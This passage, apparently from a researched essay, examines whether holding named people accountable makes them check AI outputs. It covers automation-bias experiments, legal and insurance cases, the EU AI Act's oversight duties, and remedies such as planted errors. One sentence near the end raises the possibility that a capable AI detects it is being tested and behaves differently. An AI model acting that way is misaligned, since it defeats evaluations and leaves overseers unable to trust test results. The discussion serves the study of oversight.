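The third group felt more responsible but didn't check significantly more than the first. For the first job, its members opened an average of 10.5 of the most detailed pages about applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions and 15.2 in the group that had been warned about errors. All three groups chose about equally well, picking more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for more checking to improve their choices.

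The experiment also doesn't rule out that responsibility helps. With groups of this size, the effect of responsibility could plausibly have been anything from four fewer of those pages to eight more. People who checked more tended to choose better applicants, so checking was worth doing.

Unlike a warning about errors, a notice about responsibility gives people no information about the machine. Someone who already thinks the dashboard is reliable can accept full responsibility and still see no reason to open the details. This fits the Butler Snow case, where the lawyer who signed the motions knew he was responsible for them but did not know that some of the citations came from ChatGPT.

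Kupfer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that accountability improves decisions when people answer for how they decide but not when they answer for the result. That doesn't fit their experiment very well, because they told the third group to expect questions about its reasoning. Another explanation they mention may be better. People in a laboratory tend to expect someone to judge their performance, so the group with basic instructions may have felt somewhat accountable too.

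Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tried to reduce that problem by keeping authority figures away. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in their own and the automated partner's scores. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which describes a 40-person test of this design, found that people who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the AI and took more time. The extra thought led them to cooperate more with the machine, so accountability doesn't always make people rely on it less.

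### Paying people to be right

Paying people according to their accuracy is closer to a legal penalty than interviewing them is, though the sums in these experiments are tiny. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the researchers deliberately used an AI model that nearly always got these details wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know", which is the closest equivalent in any of these experiments to refusing to sign.

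In three of the experiments, the researchers offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. "I don't know" cost nothing. One of these experiments had 843 participants and reminded them of the payments before every question:

| Condition | Answered "I don't know" | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
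| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% |

Payment reduced the average number of times people asked the AI for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and they got more answers right. But even when a wrong answer cost them money, people with access to the AI said "I don't know" about a fifth as often as people without it. Another experiment, in which the advice appeared automatically, had almost the same result.

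An earlier experiment in the series helps to explain why the money didn't do more. When participants were playing for money, their average confidence was 73.5 points with AI and 37.7 without it. Someone with a 74% chance of being right should answer, because she would gain almost 5 cents a question on average. But participants with AI got 17% right and lost more than 6 cents a question. They responded sensibly to the payments, but badly overestimated how likely they were to be right. A larger penalty would have made them more willing to say "I don't know" only if it had also made them doubt the AI, or if it had been much larger than the reward.

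The design is harder to apply to professionals because the AI was nearly always wrong, so almost any drop in reliance would improve accuracy. The experiments therefore can't show whether payment made people better at telling good advice from bad or just less willing to take advice. Marcoccia and colleagues chose bad advice on purpose, since following good advice can be sensible. They also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which the AI's accuracy varied without participants knowing. People who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

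The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2026) resembles the work of checking documents. Its 2,784 participants had to decide whether an AI had extracted the right numbers from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and they could check each answer against the table. A bonus for high accuracy made no meaningful difference.

A small change to the form had a larger effect. When participants who flagged an error also had to type in the correct number, they flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong numbers. Typing a number takes only seconds, but accepting the AI's number took less effort. Many organisations ask employees to write down their reasons when they overrule a system, but not when they agree with it. This may document disagreements well but also make them rarer. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort, though it would take more time.

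People's general attitude to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate. The researchers measured scepticism but didn't manipulate it, so other differences between the participants could explain part of this, and hiring sceptics as reviewers might help less than the result suggests.

*When Thinking Pays Off* found in an experiment that paying people in a way designed to reward their own thinking reduced their overreliance on AI and improved the result they reached with it. Together with the results on emissions reports, this suggests that the form of an incentive matters at least as much as whether there is one. A penalty for any bad outcome is a crude incentive because the signer can avoid it through luck as well as care.

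### When having to explain yourself helps

Psychologists studied accountability between people for decades before they tested it with machines. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people need to know that they will have to explain it. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants to know how they reached the decision rather than only how it turned out.

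When people learn that they will be held accountable matters, because those who have already committed to a decision tend to look for reasons they were right. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* defended the invented cases in their filing for weeks after the other side questioned them, though by then they also had misconduct to hide. A reviewer who learns of an audit only after approving a thousand AI recommendations may similarly spend her effort on justifying them.

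People who know what their audience wants to hear can say it instead of thinking the question through. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often improves effort and decisions, but that anticipating someone else's preferences can make decisions worse. Suppose a reviewer reports to the executive who bought the AI system and has promised savings from it. She knows which answer he prefers, so being accountable to him gives her a reason to agree with the machine.

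Wilkins objects that people can usually guess the audience's views in practice, because they answer to managers or voters whose opinions are familiar. That is a fair criticism, but a regulator can make its standards clear without revealing which answer it would prefer. A bank could tell loan officers exactly what evidence a good decision needs, then have someone outside the lending department question them about a random sample of loans, including some they approved and some they refused. The officers would know what the questioner was looking for, but couldn't please her by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the AI.

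#### Answering for the process or the outcome

People under *process accountability* answer for how they made a decision, while those under *outcome accountability* answer for the result. American engineers face process accountability when a board disciplines them for plan stamping, and US certifying officers face mostly outcome accountability. The British reasonable-steps rule combines the two, because a regulator needs both a breach by the bank and a failing in the manager's conduct.

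Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* that people made better judgements when they had to justify their procedure, but not when they answered only for the outcome. One likely reason is that people who answer for outcomes worry about the result without learning what to do differently, while people who expect to be asked what they compared something with know to make a comparison.

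More thought doesn't always produce a better answer. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they tried to use everything they had. An AI system that supplies ten pages of explanation with each recommendation could cause the same problem. A reviewer who knows she must justify herself may read all ten and be more impressed by the recommendation, even if none of the pages bears on whether it is right.

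Later work has qualified the preference for process accountability. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability did better than outcome accountability in simple tasks where people could weigh each piece of evidence separately and add up the results. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one piece of evidence depended on another, as it often does when a doctor judges whether a patient's symptoms, history and test results fit together. A rule that makes people justify each step might therefore improve a doctor's decisions less than those of a payment clerk checking invoices against delivery records.

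The other qualification comes from an unusually long experiment in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), which assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. However, those who answered for their method were better at sharing useful knowledge.

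The forecasters could learn from events because each question eventually had a known answer, which probably explains much of the advantage of outcome accountability. A radiologist who learns within months which of her patients had cancer is in a similar position. But if a loan officer wrongly refuses someone, she and the people who could hold her to account may never find out, and accountability for outcomes can't teach her much about errors that nobody discovers.

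### Conditions the laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments put a participant's career at risk. Someone who ignores a 10-cent loss might check every page if she could lose her licence, but a larger threat could also make her more defensive, like a radiologist who accepts nearly every alarm for fear of a lawsuit. Researchers can't ethically threaten people's licences, but a legislature could test this by introducing a new liability rule in some randomly chosen offices a year before the others and comparing errors in the two groups.

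The experiments with machines were also short. Skitka's first group of students worked for a little over an hour, while Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Wilkins points out that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. A warning that someone will ask questions may work well in the first week but stop working if nobody ever asks.

Most of the machines made far more mistakes than an employer would accept. Skitka's aid was wrong in 12 of 100 events, and the aids in the combat task were wrong in at least 20%. Testing accountability with rare errors would take a much larger experiment. If reviewers normally miss 40% of a system's mistakes and accountability cuts this to 20%, researchers would need about 80 mistakes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With one mistake in 1,000 cases, that means 80,000 cases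 per group, which 50 reviewers handling 300 cases a day could finish in less than six days. A large insurer or payment office could manage that, but the reviewers would first need months of ordinary work with the system to get used to its being right. Someone would also have to establish the correct answers independently, or plant mistakes as rare as the system's own.

The last gap matters more as AI improves. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so checking could only help them. A professional may have only her own judgement to check against, and it may be worse than the AI's. If a system is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, an accountable reviewer who examines every case might correct eight of the mistakes but also overturn 2% of the 990 correct answers, adding about 20 new mistakes. The final result would have about 22 mistakes instead of 10. A study that counted only the errors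 she caught would record an 80% success rate.

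## What separates real control from a signature

Accountability made some people in the experiments check a machine's work more carefully, but a signer also has to recognise a mistake and be able to reject it. The people in the real cases differed in how much they had to sign, what they could check it against and what they stood to lose.

| Named person | Answers for | Decisions per person | Check independent of the AI | Chance and size of a penalty | Main defence | Effect on delegation |
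|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British senior bank manager | A business area | None personally, perhaps millions by the system | The bank's own tests, if it runs any | Fines are rare; £81,620 in the TSB case | Reasonable steps | Few AI agents have broad autonomy, mostly for other reasons |
| US certifying officer | Each payment | 1.2 million a month in one old system | Delivery records, if she opens them | Probably a small chance; the whole payment | Diligence, or good faith and value received | Clerks signed totals, but GAO blocked one plan to check less |
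| US engineer | Each design she seals | About four a week with AI, in an invented example | Her own calculation from the true loads | Chance unknown; her licence | She controlled the work and wasn't careless | AI can draft, but the rules discourage sealing in bulk |
| Insurer's medical director | Each denial | About 60,000 a month, as reported | The patient's file | No known penalties | She has hardly needed one | Almost complete, if the reporting is right |
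| Doctor treating patients | Each patient's care | Often dozens a day | The scan itself, but nothing similar for a sepsis score | Insurers usually pay; her licence in serious cases | A competent doctor would have done the same | Wide use, and mock jurors blame doctors who ignore an alarm |
| Lawyer | Each filing she signs | Few filings, each with many citations | A legal database | Chance unknown; a median of $3,000 when courts ordered payment | A reasonable inquiry | No clear restraint; an unknown share don't check |
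| Uber's test operator | One car's safety | Constant watching | A clear view of the road | Small until someone dies; then a conviction and three years' probation | Attentive driving | Uber left one person to watch, and she stopped watching |

The size of the penalty is a poor predictor of whether people review what they sign. Mortgage employees risked prison for swearing false affidavits and still signed thousands a month without reading the records. The number of decisions is a better predictor, since nobody could have examined 60,000 denials or 1.2 million payments in a month. But people don't always check even when they have time. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and *Johnson v. Dunn* had only a few citations to look up and still didn't do it.

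Nearly everyone in the table could have checked the AI's output against something else. Most of these cases came to light because someone didn't check, so the table can't show how often a signature works as intended.

### What a signer needs

A signer stops an error only if she examines the case, recognises the error and then refuses to approve it:

share of errors stopped = chance she examines × chance she recognises × chance she refuses

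Suppose, using invented figures, that the person who signs examines 90% of cases and recognises 80% of the errors in them, but refuses to sign only half the time when she recognises one, because refusing annoys her manager. She would stop 36% of the errors. A heavier penalty that made her examine every case would raise this to 40%. If her manager instead welcomed objections, and she refused 90% of the time when she recognised an error, she would stop 65%. If any of the three rates were zero, she would stop no errors, however high the other two were.

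The cases suggest five conditions for keeping all three chances high:

- time to examine whatever she answers for
- enough knowledge to recognise an error, including where the AI tends to fail
- evidence that doesn't come from the AI
- authority to refuse without losing her job
- a penalty that also reaches whoever sets her workload

The medical directors and payment clerks lacked time. Cranford had time, but didn't know that some citations came from ChatGPT. A doctor who sees a sepsis score has no independent evidence of its accuracy unless the hospital or vendor supplies test results. Vasquez could brake, but she couldn't restore the second operator. The managers who had removed that person faced no charges.

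Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by combining law, psychology, philosophy and computer science. Their overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and the intention to reduce risk. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no power. If the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, she lacks control over her own actions in their sense. They argue that meeting the first three conditions is enough to make someone morally responsible, so lacking any of those three weakens the case for blaming the overseer when oversight fails.

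The five conditions make control possible but don't guarantee it. Reeves could have looked up the citations he took from ChatGPT, but he didn't. The five conditions don't explain this case, but the requirement of good intentions helps to.

How much time and knowledge an accountable person needs depends on what she answers for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who correct individual outputs, people who watch the system's performance over time, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. A senior manager who answers for a lending system needs to study its error rates but doesn't need to read each application. The payment clerks answered for each payment but saw only the totals. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

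### Does a human overseer protect the public or the institution?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. It concluded that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. In the experiments it cites, people often overrode algorithms in ways that made decisions worse, and explanations sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more.

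Green argues that oversight rules therefore do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it. One of his examples is Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system mismatched him. The detective and commanding officer faced discipline, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

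He also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that let judges consider a computer-generated score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use the score unless it sometimes changes sentences, and if it does, the judge's independence gives less protection than the court supposed.

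Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human almost never disagrees with the machine. Rare disagreement is a reasonable warning sign, but setting a target rate of disagreement would be a bad idea. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and its overseers feel obliged to overrule it in 5%, at least four in five of the answers they change will have been correct.

British regulators start from a different failure, that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis. In their view, unless the law holds a named person accountable, no one inside the firm has a personal reason to object to a profitable system.

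The table gives Green a good deal of support. Cigna argued in court that its doctors made the decisions, though this didn't persuade the judge at that stage. Uber didn't have to send Arizona a safety statement, because Vasquez was in the car. Each company tried to benefit, or did benefit, from having a person there, whether or not that person checked anything.

But his argument doesn't fit Abarca or Gillum, who held senior positions and could have delayed or rejected the work. Oversight also doesn't always fail. In the Swedish breast-screening programme, radiologists found more cancers when they worked with AI. Green leaves open how far better training and design could improve oversight.

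The case for naming someone has less direct evidence behind it. None of the cases includes a named person who refused to use an AI system for fear of a penalty. The closest evidence is that British firms wanted clearer guidance on liability before delegating more, and that GAO warned certifying officers they would risk liability by relying on a poor sampling plan.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his criticism largely doesn't apply to a manager who answers for the whole system. He too wants accountability to shift towards leaders. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and show by experiment that staff could oversee it before adopting it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm. Cambridge,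 Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

A legislature could combine the two ideas by making the head of the agency sign the justification and answer for its claims about the tests. This would be harder to copy at a bank because customers don't vote on its lending model, though a regulator could review the justification. The justification could also become a formality, like many of the records banks keep.

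### The EU's duty without personal liability

On paper, the EU's AI Act gives overseers better conditions than most of the people in the table had, but it sets no personal penalty for them. Under the duties reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system.

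Deployers, usually the organisations that use the systems, have separate duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to choose overseers with "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The amended AI Act on EUR-Lex sets penalties for "operators", a term that covers providers and deployers but not employees whom a deployer assigns to oversee a system. A deployer that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The definition of a deployer, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) quote in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, includes individuals, so a doctor with her own practice could be fined as one. Other laws, such as those on malpractice, still apply to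 employees.

These duties meet some of the five conditions. Overseers must have knowledge and authority, and the fine falls on the organisation that sets their workload. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. It requires two people to verify a result separately only when a system identifies someone biometrically, for example by their face. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement. If both people see the machine's proposed match before they look at the evidence, the second person's check may add little.

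Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only providers have to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias occurs at the deployer and depends partly on conditions there. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system may require knowing what the right decision was. Awareness is also a modest remedy, since in Skitka's experiment teaching students about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

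None of these oversight duties applies yet. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

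### Who finally pays

A fine gives someone a reason to check only if she expects to pay it herself. The FCA bars firms from paying fines it imposes on their employees, and from arranging or claiming on insurance that would cover those fines. Since the ban also applies to insurance companies the FCA regulates, an executive can't easily buy the cover herself. She can insure her legal costs, which may exceed the fine in a long investigation. Delaware, by contrast, lets companies cover fines for directors who acted in good faith.

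At an error rate of 1%, a check cost the grants official in the opening example £20 and saved her £80 by reducing her risk of a £200,000 penalty.

| Arrangement | What a check saves her | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|
| She pays the whole penalty | £80 | Yes |
| Insurance covers all but the first £10,000 | £4 | No |
| Her employer covers everything | £0 | No |
| She pays it all, but earns an extra £5,000 a year | £80 | Yes |

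Extra pay preserves the accountable person's incentive to check, because she gets it whether or not she is fined. But it weakens liability as a limit on delegation, since it may persuade her to accept a job she would have refused as too risky. It may also attract people who underestimate the risk.

Government employees have a particular claim to some compensation. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which officials accept limits on their discretion in exchange for carrying little blame for decisions that follow the rules. A law that makes officials personally liable for an AI system's mistakes takes away part of that protection.

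Insurance can also improve safety. A malpractice insurer that covers thousands of doctors can find patterns in their mistakes that no single doctor would see, and can charge more to hospitals that don't test their AI. In the 1980s, after Harvard's teaching hospitals set standards for monitoring patients under anaesthetic, their insurer lowered anaesthetists' premiums. Insurers also can't take on a suspension or the loss of a licence, so the individual still bears those penalties.

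### Remedies for rubber-stamping

Planted errors have the best evidence behind them, though most of it comes from other kinds of work. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they missed one. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed why this might help. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards.

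Planting errors also directly measures how well reviewers catch mistakes, which an override rate can't do. If an office plants 200 errors a year and its reviewers catch 120, their true detection rate is probably between 53% and 67%. That figure applies to the AI's own errors only if the planted ones resemble them. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. In Spatola's research, people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers later missed even obvious errors.

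*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a field experiment on audits of village road projects in Indonesia. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to certainty, missing spending fell by eight percentage points. But officials gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, so some of the misconduct may have moved to areas the auditors didn't check.

If auditors looked only at the payments an AI approved, refusing would become the safe choice, so they should sample refusals too. If an AI refuses 3,000 applicants and auditors find that 15 of 300 sampled refusals were wrong, it probably refused about 150 people wrongly. The auditors should decide each case before they see what the AI or the signer decided.

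Sending people fewer cases would give them more time for each. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI offers a set of possible answers that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system decides by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. The method made people more accurate in certain tasks. But nobody reviews the cases the system decides by itself, including those it gets wrong, so the organisation would still need to audit some of them.

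People who object at work have good reason to fear the consequences. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined fraud at large American companies. Among employees named as having exposed it, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This is stronger evidence that signers need protection than that any particular protection works. A promising model is the right of US certifying officers to ask for a legal opinion before paying. Similarly, the signer for an AI system could send a doubtful case to someone who doesn't answer to the executive responsible for the system's savings.

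Sharing liability with the firm would reach whoever sets the workload, but its effect depends on what excuses the firm. In *Mata* the firm shared the penalty with its lawyers, whereas Butler Snow avoided one partly because it had a written policy. If a policy alone protects a firm, the firm has a reason to write one and leave its quotas unchanged.

Heavier liability for firms could also discourage them from measuring the problem. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that a firm may look less hard for wrongdoing if what it finds can later count against it. For example, if an insurer tests its doctors with planted errors and finds that they miss 80%, patients' lawyers could use that result against it. A legislature could reduce the penalty for firms that measure how well their staff check for errors and promptly fix the problems they find,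 and increase it for firms that never measured.

### When nobody can verify the work

All these remedies assume that somebody, given enough time, can tell whether the AI was right. That may stop being true. Gaube and colleagues list open questions for researchers, including what should happen when effective oversight is impossible.

Sometimes a person can check an answer she could not have found herself. She may not be able to devise the best timetable for 5,000 trains, but a simple program can confirm that no two of them use the same track at once. In other cases, she can wait to see whether the answer was right, as when an AI predicts which machines will break down next month. In the hardest cases, neither check is practical. If an AI recommends how a pension fund should invest for the next 40 years, using reasoning that no analyst can follow, the result will be known only long after the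 person who signed has retired.

A second AI could review the first one's work, which would help if the two made different mistakes. But systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

A person could still honestly certify several facts about such a system:

- which version the organisation tested, on what cases, and how often it was wrong
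- what kinds of decision it may make, and where it must hand over to a person
- what results would make her stop it, and who watches for them
- when she last switched it off in a trial, and how the work continued

She should add that she hasn't verified the individual decisions. Otherwise, readers could take her signature to mean that she had, just as patients may assume a doctor verified a denial that carries the doctor's name.

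The test results would also need careful wording. If a system makes no errors in 5,000 test cases, the accountable person can be fairly confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 0.06%. At a million decisions a year, that still allows up to 600 mistakes. The test can include only cases with known answers, which are probably easier than those the organisation most wants the AI to handle. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

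A manager can lose the practical ability to stop an AI system even if the off switch still works. Suppose the AI handles 6,000 cases a day and the remaining staff can handle 300. Switching it off would add 5,700 cases to the backlog every day, so a manager would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. To certify honestly that she can stop the system, she needs enough trained people, or an older system, to keep the most urgent work going.

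Some organisations won't be able to make even these statements. Schmitz and Bryson would allow AI in government only where the people who work with it can verify that it works correctly, and Green would leave a decision to humans if it needs a lot of individual judgement and the algorithm isn't trustworthy. Both rules lead to worse results when the AI would have done better than the people, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

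A false certificate of this kind would deserve a serious personal penalty, because the signer could have checked every statement in it. If she claims to have switched the system off in a trial that never took place, a court can establish that the claim is false without understanding how the AI works. Punishing her for an error in the AI's reasoning that no one could have found would be much harder to justify.
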